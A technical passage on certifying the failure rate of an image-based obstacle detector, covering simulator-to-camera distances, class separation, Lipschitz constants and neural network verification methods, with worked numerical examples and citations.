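The same problem can arise with realistic data. In the earlier day-and-night example, night scenes make up 10% of the simulated images and 30% of the real ones. If no night image lies within ξ of a day image, at least 20% of the real images have no partner, even if the simulator renders every night scene perfectly. The relaxed bound then exceeds 20%, although the true failure rate is 0.37%. Without η, the bound might be too low. The makers can avoid both problems by weighting the test images so that night scenes count for 30%.

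### Wrong outputs and changing labels

So far the bad region has depended only on the classifier's output. This is enough for the obstacle detector, because every image under P and Q has the same label.

When engineers want to bound wrong outputs of every kind, the count can omit errors if a test image and its operational partner have different correct labels. Suppose a classifier outputs "truck" throughout the ball around a test image of a truck, so the procedure doesn't flag that image. If the operational partner is an image of a car, the classifier is wrong about the partner, but the count doesn't include the error.

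The theorem therefore needs a coupling in which paired inputs also have the same label. Then, if the classifier is wrong about X, its output at X differs from the label that X and Z share. Since X lies in the ball around Z, a sound verifier cannot certify that ball, so the procedure flags Z. If some pairs have different labels, η must include the fraction of those pairs as well as the fraction that are too far apart.

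One way to guarantee equal labels is to show that inputs of different classes are never close together. Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. If the combined operational and test inputs are r-separated, any pair less than 2r apart must have the same label, so the bound on wrong outputs is valid for any ξ below 2r.

The count becomes less useful once ξ exceeds r. Take two test inputs of different classes that are exactly 2r apart. If ξ is at least r, the point halfway between them lies in both balls. Any class the classifier outputs there differs from the label of at least one of the two inputs, so the procedure must flag that input. Even a perfect classifier would have a positive count.

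Yang and colleagues measured the separation of four image datasets in the maximum norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The distances below are between training images of different classes:

| Dataset | Usual ball radius | Smallest distance, 2r | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
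| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For the first three datasets, r is about 1.5 to 3.7 times the usual radius. The factor of three to seven given earlier for r is correct only for 2r.

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few images. SVHN contains one image twice with different labels, so its strict separation is zero. Yang and colleagues removed that pair and one very noisy image, three of 73,257 images. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. Exceptions this rare barely affect the bound, because they add only their small share of the data to η.

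A more serious limitation is that these distances are only between images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes might come closer together in an unlimited sample. Their CIFAR-10 figures limit how common this can be, because none of the 10,000 test images was within 0.212 of a training image of another class. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.03% of new images from the same source would be that close to one of those training images, at 95% confidence. This limit doesn't apply to images from another source, and a bound on wrong outputs in use needs the separation between test inputs and operational ones.

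Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that the class separation measured in a dataset can be badly wrong for inputs from outside it. They altered MNIST digits to make people read a different digit, changing no pixel by more than a set limit of 0.3 or 0.4. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. An automated method succeeded on 21% of 100 images at 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers, editing images by hand, succeeded on 26% and 88%. Both limits are far smaller than the 0.737 that separates the classes in the dataset.

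The team also tested a network proven to keep its correct output on at least 87% of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. The count's worst-case rate of wrong outputs at ξ = 0.4 is therefore at most 13%. On the 50 images that the researcher had altered by hand, the network disagreed with the human labels 88% of the time. If the operational inputs were images like these, each would be within 0.4 of a test image, and the bound of about 13% would still be far too low. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original image's label, which no longer applies to most of the altered images.

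This does not refute the bound for ordinary handwriting. The condition on labels applies only to pairs that the coupling produces, so an image that never occurs in use cannot violate it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an unlimited dataset made like MNIST might contain none of their altered images, because its digits are all centred and straightened. But that processing also makes the separation of such a dataset weak evidence about less tidy camera images.

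Labels can change even within the small radii common in robustness studies. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a robust CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of up to 8/255, or 0.031, per pixel. The attack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify those altered images. By their criteria, 727 no longer fitted the original label. In 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same new class as the classifier. The rest of the 727 images showed no clear object. The exact numbers are uncertain because the three team members were the only human raters.

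These images affect the count in the opposite direction from the altered digits. The classifier's output changed for every one, so the procedure would flag the originals. Where people agree with the new output, the classifier has arguably made no mistake, so flagging the original makes the bound too high. The bound becomes too low only when the correct class changes and the output does not.

A measured separation can therefore help rule out radii that are too large for labels to stay constant, but it cannot show that a radius is large enough. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) use r as the radius of a random-noise test, which allows each CIFAR-10 pixel to change by up to 27/255. They chose r because a classifier could in principle withstand all noise of that size, and they state that the choice is not based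 on physical knowledge of the disturbances. The distance between a simulated image and its matching camera image depends on the renderer, the lens and the sensor, and may be well above or below r.

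## What the test data require of the radius

The bound holds only if ξ is at least the distance between P and Q. That distance depends on the simulator, the camera and the choice of test scenes, so the makers of the obstacle detector can work it out without looking at the classifier. One way is to split the change from a camera image to its simulated counterpart into smaller changes, find an upper limit on the size of each, and add up the limits.

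### Adding up the radius

By the triangle inequality, the distance between two images is never more than the length of a detour through a third. The same rule holds for W∞. If R is any intermediate distribution, joining a coupling of P and R to a coupling of R and Q gives a coupling of P and Q, so

W∞(P, Q) ≤ W∞(P, R) + W∞(R, Q).

Suppose the simulator can place the car only at positions 0.1 m apart across the lane. A real car is then at most 0.05 m from one of these positions. Suppose also that moving the simulated car changes each pixel at a rate of at most 4 per metre, and that a rendering differs from a camera image of exactly the same scene by at most 0.1 in any pixel. Let R be the distribution of renderings at the real cars' exact positions. The step from P to R costs 0.1, and the step from R to Q costs 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so

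ξ = 4 per metre × 0.05 m + 0.1 = 0.3

in the maximum norm. This is about ten times the radius that robustness studies commonly use for CIFAR-10. The simulator must also use each position as often as real cars are closest to it.

The rendering error of 0.1 includes sensor noise if the makers measured it on single photographs. If they averaged many exposures of each scene, they removed the noise and must add it as a separate term. Noise often has no strict maximum. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each of 10,000 pixels, for example, the chance that at least one pixel is off by more than 0.03 is about 0.002%. The makers can then use ξ = 0.33 and add 0.002% to η, the share of images without a close partner.

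The order of the steps determines what the makers have to measure. The route above goes from the photograph to a rendering at the same position, and then to a rendering at the nearest simulator position, so it needs a limit on the rendering error at every position a real car might take. If the makers have compared photographs with renderings only at the simulator's positions, they must first go from the photograph at the real position to a photograph at the simulator position. That step depends on how fast the camera's image changes with position, which is harder to establish than how fast a rendering changes, because the renderer is a program that engineers can analyse.

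### From metres to pixels

The figure of 4 per metre is a Lipschitz constant of the renderer. It bounds how fast the image changes as the car moves. It is separate from the classifier's constant L, which matters only when a verifier checks a ball.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, use the classifier's constant in a similar calculation. They start with a square of inputs for which a network's outputs are provably safe, and enlarge it by 0.01 on each side. Every new input is then less than 0.02 from a verified one. With a network constant of 100, the output can change by at most 2, so if the verified outputs lie between 1 and 8, the new ones lie between −1 and 10, which is within the safe range of −10 to 10. A nearby verified input is enough here because the proof covers every input in the original square, whereas a bound on a failure rate also requires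 the frequencies to match.

The renderer's constant depends on the scene. In a 100 by 100 image from a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels, moving the camera sideways by 1 m shifts an object 20 m away by 100 × 1/20 = 5 pixels. If neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.8, each pixel changes by at most 5 × 0.8 = 4 per metre. For an object 5 m away, the constant is 16 per metre and ξ rises to 0.9, which allows almost any image. Higher resolution makes the problem worse. With ten times as many pixels across the image and equally sharp edges, a movement of 0.05 m shifts an object 20 m away by 2.5 pixels, enough to turn a black pixel white.

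Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive such constants from geometry. When a camera views a flat surface, such as a runway or a traffic sign, an exact formula called a homography maps each point in one view to a point in another. They use this formula to calculate how fast each pixel can change as the camera moves or turns. By their calculation, turning a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sideways by one degree shifts the centre of the image by about 17 pixels. Small errors in the camera's direction can therefore matter more than small errors in its position.

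Their constants do not hold everywhere. The formula divides by a quantity that reaches zero at a certain angle, where the position it gives jumps. In their tests this happened only at angles between 72° and 90°, far beyond the small turns they verified. They also assume that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view of the surface as the camera moves.

*To Do or Not to Do* (2026), on robots that learn from demonstrations, has a similar restriction. A point's position in the image has a Lipschitz constant if the set of camera poses is closed, bounded and free of degenerate cases. But the paper's visibility score for the point drops to zero when it leaves the image, so a constant that is valid inside the view may not hold across its edge.

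Exact formulas are usually unavailable for real cameras. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes work that replaces the camera with a surrogate, such as a neural network trained to generate the camera's images. Engineers can analyse the surrogate, but they have to add its error to ξ.

Methods that certify a classifier against rotations use the same kind of calculation. *TSS* (2020) rotates an image by a finite set of angles and certifies a ball around each resulting sample. The proof covers all angles in between if every rotated image is less than the certified radius from a sample. For instance, if the samples are 0.1° apart and the image changes by at most 2 per degree, every rotated image is within 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 of a sample.

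A ball of radius 0.3 also contains a vast number of images that no camera movement could produce. Some researchers therefore replace the ball with a smaller set. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) computes a set containing every image a camera could take of a known target from an uncertain position. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides a scene into objects, moves each one, and computes bounds on every pixel of the recombined image.

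Even with such sets, many test images may fail the check. Durand and colleagues tested a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of up to 10 cm, and 1% for turns of up to 1°. The network was not trained for robustness, so these results may be unusually poor. For handwritten digits, the certified share was 76% for turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5°, and zero for up to 10°.

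### Measuring the gap with pairs

The makers can also measure the whole gap at once. They drive a real car, record its position and surroundings, and render each scene at the nearest simulator position. The distance between each photograph and its rendering includes the effects of position, rendering and noise. If the photographs follow P and the renderings follow Q, the probability that a pair is more than ξ apart is the η of the relaxed bound.

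Suppose the makers collect 500 independent pairs and find none more than 0.3 apart. By the rule of three, η is at most 0.6% at 95% confidence. If they also flag 31 of 1,000 test images at this radius and compute each limit at 97.5% confidence, the failure rate is at most 4.4% + 0.7% = 5.1% at 95% confidence. If two of the 500 pairs had been more than 0.3 apart, the 95% limit on η alone would be about 1.3%.

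Setting ξ to the largest measured distance and η to zero would be wrong, because a larger distance may not have occurred yet. If one photograph in 10,000 comes from a muddy lens and is 0.9 from its rendering, there is a 95% chance that 500 pairs include no such photograph. The makers cannot determine the true maximum from any number of pairs without further assumptions.

If the largest measured distance is 0.27, the makers can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of all pairs are more than 0.27 apart. They may set ξ to the largest distance after seeing the measurements, provided they count flagged images on a separate test set.

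In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) prove bounds of this kind for robots. They reduce each simulated run to a single number, its cost, and bound either a quantile of the cost or the probability of failure. These bounds depend only on the number of runs and the confidence level, however complex the robot is. The distance between two images is also a single number, so the number of pixels does not affect how many pairs the makers need.

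Vincent and colleagues also show that choosing the best of several control policies requires a correction. This applies to renderers too. If the makers try ten renderers and keep the one with the lowest limit, they can compute each limit at 99.5% confidence, which raises the 0.6% to about 1.1%. The paper's main results assume that the simulator is exact. Extensions allow for a difference between simulation and reality, but the user has to specify how large it may be.

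A limit on the average distance within pairs is less informative than a limit on the share of pairs that are far apart. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which moves driving policies from a simulator to a real car, assumes a limit on the average difference between simulated and real observations. If the average is 0.03, up to 10% of the pairs could still be 0.3 apart.

The main weakness of paired data is that the drives may not represent normal use. If the makers photograph only a test track in good weather, their limit on η applies only to those conditions.

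### Unpaired images

Because collecting pairs takes effort, the makers may have only 1,000 photographs and 1,000 renderings of unrelated scenes. They can still match the photographs one-to-one with the renderings so that the largest distance within any match is as small as possible. To test a radius, a program links every photograph to all renderings within that radius and checks whether these links allow a complete matching. It then searches for the smallest radius that does. García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, note that this min-max matching distance is the W∞ distance between the two samples.

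The makers need the distance between P and Q, however. Let P_n and Q_n be the distributions that give equal weight to each of the n photographs and each of the n renderings. By the triangle inequality,

W∞(P, Q) ≤ W∞(P, P_n) + W∞(P_n, Q_n) + W∞(Q_n, Q).

The matching gives only the middle term. The other two are the distances between each sample and its source. If the makers treat their test images as the whole of Q, they need no binomial correction, but ξ has to cover the distance from Q_n to Q.

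### How fast a sample approaches its source

García Trillos and Slepčev prove how quickly W∞(P, P_n) shrinks as n grows. Let d be the number of dimensions. For d ≥ 3,

W∞(P, P_n) ≤ C (ln n / n)^(1/d),

except with a probability that falls at least as fast as 1/n. For d = 2, the rate is (ln n)^(3/4) / n^(1/2). The theorem requires independent samples from a bounded, connected region whose boundary is not too irregular. P must have a density on this region that stays between two positive limits. The constant C depends on the region, on those limits and on how small the exceptional probability should be. García Trillos and Slepčev do not give its value, so the theorem describes the rate but does not supply a radius.

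The power 1/d comes from volume. A thousand points can be spaced 0.1 apart in a three-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and halving the spacing takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many. In d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many. The logarithm appears because random points leave some gaps larger than a regular grid would. García Trillos and Slepčev also show that the rate cannot be improved in general.

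An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. The table gives the factor (ln n / n)^(1/d) for that case and for two smaller ones:

| Dimensions d | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 784 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

For d = 784 and n = 10,000, the factor is 0.99 with or without the logarithm. A hundred times as many images would reduce it by about 0.5%. Without the logarithm, halving the radius would take 2^784 times as many images, a number with 237 digits.

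Real image data may not meet the conditions. Liu, Liu and Lu (2018), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance*, give an example in which inputs are spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A random sample rarely splits exactly in half between them. If 510 of 1,000 points fall on the left, the excess 1% must be paired with probability on the right, at least 1/3 away. Any uneven split therefore keeps W∞ at 1/3 or more, however large the sample is. Day and night scenes could produce the same effect. Leaving the excess 1% unpaired and adding it to η solves this problem, but convergence within each group is still slow.

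The same paper proves an explicit limit in one dimension. For inputs between 0 and 1 with a density of at least λ everywhere, the distance at 95% confidence is at most

(1/λ) × √(ln 40 / (2n)).

With λ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, this is 0.027. The makers could apply it to the car's position instead of its images. Suppose they record 10,000 independent positions across a strip 1 m wide, and the simulator draws its positions from this record. The W∞ distance between the recorded positions and the operational distribution is then at most 0.027 m. With the renderer constant of 4 per metre, this adds only about 0.11 to ξ. A full camera pose has six dimensions, three for position and three for direction, and weather and traffic add more, but the total is still far smaller than the number of pixels.

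Images might also vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, show that samples approach their source faster when the data have a low intrinsic dimension, for example when they lie on a curved surface in the larger space. Their results concern Wasserstein distances of finite order, which average the distances within pairs rather than take the largest. *Continuum Limits of Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on data clouds* (2023) discusses limits on W∞ itself for data on such surfaces. If road images had an intrinsic dimension of ten, the factor for 10,000 images would be about 0.5. To use this, the makers would have to know the dimension and the constant C for their images.

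A more sophisticated estimate of P would not avoid the problem either. Singh and Póczos prove that, without further assumptions, no estimate typically improves on the sample itself by more than a constant factor.

The sample can at least show that a radius is too small. Under the conditions in *Uniform Sobolev inequalities on geometric graphs* (2026), W∞ in d dimensions is at least ℓ/(2√d), where ℓ is the shortest distance for which joining all sample points within ℓ of each other produces a connected network. For 784 dimensions the divisor is 56, so the check would detect only radii that are far too small.

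### Computing a limit from the data

The rates above must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, instead compute a limit from the data at hand. They use one set of samples to divide the space into regions and count how many samples from another set fall into each. From these counts, they compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each region's probability. They then solve an optimization program to find an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between a simplified version of the data, with one point per region, and any distribution that fits those intervals.

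The experiment tested the method on OCTMNIST, a set of medical images with 784 pixels each. It used 92,477 images for the counts and 100 regions. The new method's limit on the Wasserstein distance of order 2 was 6.92, compared with 58.87 for a standard method. This distance is the square root of the average squared distance within pairs. Pixel values span a range of 1, so no two images can be more than √784 = 28 apart in the Euclidean norm, and the standard limit therefore gives no information. The new limit is informative, but it still allows a typical difference of about 0.25 in every pixel.

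It also doesn't give a usable ξ. A limit of 6.92 on this distance implies that the share of pairs more than ξ apart is at most (6.92/ξ)², which is 48% for ξ = 10. Bringing this bound below 1% would take a radius of 69, more than twice the largest possible distance. The method works better when the data are concentrated in a small part of the space. For physics data with 50 dimensions, the limit was 0.53, compared with 11.77 from the standard method.

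### Propagating the simulator's errors

Reeb and colleagues avoid the radius. They consider a system made of several components, such as sensors and controllers. They assume that engineers have a simulation of the whole system, but real measurements only of each component on its own.

The comparison of simulated and real signals uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of samples within each set with the average similarity between the two sets. Its sampling error is at most about √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the size of the smaller set and 1 − δ is the confidence. This is about 0.02 for n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, and it does not depend on the number of dimensions.

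Their method then works through the system one component at a time:

1. Limit the discrepancy between the simulated and real inputs of the component.
2. Give weights to the real measurements of the component so that the weighted inputs respect this limit.
3. Among all such weights, find those that make the real outputs differ most from the simulated ones. The result is the limit for the next component.
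4. After the last component, find the highest failure probability that is consistent with the final limit.

The optimization in step 3 limits the method to about 1,000 measurements per component. Step 4 also relies on the assumption that the density of the system's output is non-increasing beyond the failure threshold.

The team tested the method on eight benchmark problems, each with a true failure probability of 1%. They compared it with a Clopper-Pearson limit computed from the simulation alone, and with a method that fits a second model to the measurements and uses the disagreement between the two models as a safety margin. The table shows how often each limit was too low in 40 runs:

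| Simulation | Reeb and colleagues | Clopper-Pearson | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model, correct inputs | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Inexact model, correct inputs | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Exact model, biased inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Inexact model, biased inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

With biased inputs, the two simpler methods were wrong in most runs, while the propagated limit was always valid. But the limit was also high, averaging between 13% and 93% depending on the problem, when the true probability was 1%. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that safety applications would usually need lower values, and suggest using the method as a check before expensive tests on the real system.

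The guarantee also requires that the measured inputs of each component cover all inputs that occur in use, and that the calculation include the full range of outputs. If a component's output is random, engineers need its whole distribution for each measured input. The two runs in which the limit was too low show that the guarantee can fail when the measurements are too sparse. The benchmarks had at most 16 input dimensions, but a thousand measurements would not come close to covering the possible inputs of a detector that takes whole images.

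## What the Lipschitz constant allows, and how each ball is checked

Once the makers of the obstacle detector have fixed ξ, they must check for each test image whether the detector could output "no obstacle" anywhere within ξ of it. They cannot try every image in this ball, because even if each of the 10,000 pixels could only stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there would be 3^10,000 images. They need a proof that covers the whole ball, and the simplest one uses the network's Lipschitz constant L.

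### The margin test

Treat the scores of all classes as a single list of numbers, and suppose that this list has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm. Moving the input by ξ then moves the list by at most Lξ. Let a be the amount by which the top score falls and b the amount by which the score of the bad output c rises. These are two of the changes in the list, so

a² + b² ≤ (Lξ)².

The margin shrinks by a + b. Under this limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2·L·ξ. This gives the margin test:

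if the margin exceeds √2·L·ξ, no input within ξ gets output c.

If a test image has a margin of 1.2 and the network has L = 2, the threshold at ξ = 0.3 is 0.85, so the test does not flag the image. At ξ = 0.5 the threshold rises to 1.41, so the test flags it. The larger ball may still be free of the bad output, but this test cannot show that it is.

The test rules out c's score catching up with that of the original top class, so c cannot become the output, though another class might. One comparison per image is therefore enough, whereas certifying that the output never changes requires a comparison with every other class.

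If L limits each score separately instead of the whole list, a and b can both reach Lξ, and the threshold rises to 2Lξ. For the same image at ξ = 0.3, the threshold is exactly 1.2, which equals the image's margin, so the makers would have to flag it because ties count as bad. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses this form with a separate constant for each class, and also gives a tighter form based on the difference between two scores. If brightening an image raises both scores by the same amount, for example, the margin does not change. If M is the Lipschitz constant of the difference, the image passes when its margin exceeds Mξ, and M is never more than √2·L when L limits the whole list. Hein and Andriushchenko show that, for scores that are linear functions of the input, this form gives the exact distance to the nearest change of output.

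The radius and the constant must refer to the same norm. The earlier radius of 0.3 for the gap between simulator and camera was in the maximum norm. If all 10,000 pixels change by 0.3, the Euclidean distance is 0.3 × √10,000 = 30, and with L = 2 an image would need a margin above 85. Few real pairs of images differ by 0.3 in every pixel, so the makers would do better to measure their pairs in the Euclidean norm.

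### The radius required and the radius the network can afford

Solving the margin test for the radius gives

affordable radius = margin / (√2·L).

For the image above this is 1.2/2.83 = 0.42. Each test image has its own allowed radius, which depends on the network. The required radius ξ is the same for every image and depends on the test data, as the previous section explained. The method flags an image if its allowed radius is at most ξ. With L = 2 and ξ = 0.3, it flags an image with a margin of 0.4, whose allowed radius is 0.14, but not one with a margin of 3, whose allowed radius is 1.06.

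Choosing ξ by dividing the tolerated change in the scores by L does not show that camera images lie within ξ of simulated ones. For example, a tolerance of 0.4 and L = 2 give ξ = 0.2. An input change of 0.2 cannot move the network's scores by more than 0.4, but camera images may differ from simulated ones by more than 0.2.

Such a radius is arbitrary because it depends on the scale of the scores. If the makers multiply every score by 10, the detector's output stays the same on every image. Its margins and L both become ten times as large, so the radii that L allows don't change either. But the tolerance of 0.4 now gives ξ = 0.02, even though the camera and the simulator have not changed.

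The backward calculation also removes the network's sensitivity from the count. Substituting ξ = 0.4/L into the margin test cancels L, so the margin must exceed √2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57. A detector whose scores change sharply between neighbouring images would get the same count as a stable one with the same margins, because the makers would have used smaller balls for it.

### Computing the constant

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers, and applies an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never moves two inputs further apart. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Multiplying the spectral norms of all layers therefore gives a valid L. The calculation uses only the weights, runs once per network, and takes little enough compute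 to be practical for very large networks.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is usually far above an ordinary network's true Lipschitz constant, because it combines each layer's largest stretch even when the layers stretch different directions the most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 3 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. Both spectral norms are 3, so the product is 9. But the two layers together multiply each number by at most 0.3, so the true constant is 0.3, and the allowed radii are 30 times too small.

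Computing the true constant is possible only for small networks, because the exact methods that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists take exponential time. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced a compromise, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. If the input of a ReLU changes by p, its output changes by some q between 0 and p, which implies that q(p − q) ≥ 0. LipSDP adds up a weighted version of this inequality for every neuron and searches for the weights that prove the smallest limit on the network's output change. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of matrix optimization that standard software can solve. In the two-layer example, LipSDP would find the exact constant of 0.3.

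One version of LipSDP is unsound, so its constant may be too small. It adds a variable for each pair of neurons, up to the order of n² for n neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues report that its bounds almost coincided with a lower limit on the true constant, but it assumes that q(p − q) ≥ 0 also holds for the difference between two neurons, which is false. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −2 to −1 and another's from 1 to 1.5. Their outputs rise by 0 and 0.5. The difference in input changes is p = 0.5 and the difference in output changes is q = −0.5, so q(p − q) = −0.5. LipSDP is sound when it uses variables for single neurons only.

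Speed is the other difficulty. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative polynomial-time method, but reports severe problems with networks of the depth and width used in practice. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews faster successors. ECLipsE-Fast usually gives looser bounds than the slower ECLipsE, while EP-LipSDP solves an eigenvalue problem instead and keeps LipSDP's bound.

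A network may be steep in places that no test image comes near, so the makers can use a local constant, which only has to hold inside one ball. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones. Suppose the margin is 1.2 and its constant is 2 within a distance of 0.3. The formula gives a distance of 1.2/2 = 0.6, but the makers can claim only 0.3, because the constant may not hold farther out. They also have to repeat the calculation for every image. Hein and Andriushchenko derived their formula only for networks with one hidden layer, because the work grows rapidly with more layers.

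Developers can also design the network so that the simple product is accurate. If every layer has a norm of 1, the product is 1 for any number of layers. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that these matrices add little computation to training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Once L is known, as Brau and colleagues note, certifying an image takes no more computation than running the network on it.

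A constant of 1 does not help by itself. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its L also makes the constant 1, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so every certifiable radius stays the same. The benefit comes from training, which widens the margins while the network's design keeps the constant low. Leino and colleagues train with a similar aim by giving the network an extra output for "cannot certify" and penalising the network whenever that output has the highest score. They prove that if local constants can certify a finite set of points, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on those points and can certify them all with its global constant, but training may not find it.

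### Checking a ball directly

Instead of summarising the network in one number, a verifier can follow the whole ball through the layers. It needs the weights, the test image, the radius and the bad output. A toy network from Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, shows how the methods differ. It has two inputs and computes

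p = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and q = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂),

r = max(0, 4p − 2q) and s = max(0, 2p + q),

output = −2r + s.

The test point is (0, 1) and the maximum-norm radius is 2, so x₁ lies between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3.

**Interval propagation** computes each neuron's range from the ranges in the previous layer. Here p lies between 0 and 7, q between 0 and 18, r between 0 and 28, and s between 0 and 32, so the output lies between −56 and 32. This range is correct but loose, because the method treats the neurons as independent. An output of −56 would require r = 28 and s = 0, but r = 28 requires p = 7, which makes s at least 14.

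**Linear relaxation** replaces each ReLU whose input can have either sign with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it. The verifier can then bound the output with linear functions of x₁ and x₂, which keeps track of how the neurons depend on each other. With the intervals above and zero as the lower line, this narrows the output's range to between −42 and 24.3. CROWN, the verifier in the conformal prediction experiments described earlier, works this way.

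**Branch and bound** splits the problem when the relaxation is too loose to settle it. The verifier separates the inputs that turn a neuron on from those that leave it off, and bounds each part. In the toy network, three neurons can be either on or off, so there are at most eight cases, and the network is linear within each. The exact range is −33 to about 18.9. With 1,000 such neurons, there could be 2^1,000 cases. Every complete verifier needs exponential time on some networks, according to *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026).

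Now suppose the last layer adds 45 and the output is the margin. The ball is free of the bad output if the margin stays above zero:

| Method | Proven range of the margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound (exact) | 12 to 63.9 | Clear |
| Linear relaxation | 3 to 69.3 | Clear |
| Interval propagation | −11 to 77 | Flag |
| Lipschitz constant from layer norms | −98 to 200 | Flag |

For the last row, the spectral norms multiply to about 53, and the smallest Euclidean ball containing the square of inputs has radius 2.83. All four methods are sound, but two flag a point that has no bad input near it.

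The next table compares the methods on real networks.

| Method | Result | Cost | Tightness | Network size in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | L, once per network | Very low | Very loose on ordinary networks | Almost any |
| LipSDP and successors | L, once per network | High | Tightest in polynomial time | Limited by depth and width |
| Local constant | One constant per ball | Moderate to high | Better than a global constant | Depends on the method |
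| 1-Lipschitz design | L = 1 | Special training, then one run per image | Good if training widens the margins | 1 to 2 billion parameters |
| Interval propagation | Score ranges for one ball | About two runs per image | Loose | Millions of parameters |
| Linear relaxation | Score limits for one ball | Low to moderate | Moderate | Millions of parameters |
| Branch and bound | Proof, bad input or timeout | Often minutes per ball | Exact if it finishes | Millions of parameters, with many timeouts |

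The figure of millions of parameters for verifiers comes from Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. Verifiers can process networks of that size, but they leave many balls unresolved. The annual verification competition limits each set of problems to six hours, enough for 100 balls at 3.6 minutes each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). At that rate, 1,000 images could take 60 hours. The makers can save most of this time by running the margin test first and sending only the images that fail it to a slower verifier.

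### Errors that add flags and errors that hide failures

Every method above can go wrong, but only some errors make the bound too low.

| Error | Effect on the count | Bound still valid? |
|---|---|---|
| L is too large | Extra flags | Yes |
| The relaxation is too loose, or the verifier runs out of time or memory | Extra flags | Yes |
| The verifier wrongly reports a bad input | Extra flag | Yes |
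| L is too small | Missing flags | Not guaranteed |
| An attack finds nothing and the makers clear the ball | Missing flags | Not guaranteed |
| The proof ignores rounding, or the program has a bug | Missing flags | Not guaranteed |

The second row depends on the makers counting every timeout as a flag. Dropping the unresolved images from the test set instead would remove those most likely to have a bad input nearby, so the count could be too low.

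A failed attack may have missed a bad input, but attacks can still save time. If an attack finds a bad input, the makers can flag the image without running a verifier.

Estimates of L from samples have the same weakness. The best known is CLEVER, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018). It measures the margin's slope at random points in the ball, then estimates the steepest slope anywhere in the ball using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Dividing the margin by this slope gives an estimated safe radius. CLEVER works on large ImageNet networks, for which guaranteed bounds were unavailable or useless in 2018. But Fazlyab and colleagues point out that its estimate of L need not be an upper bound.

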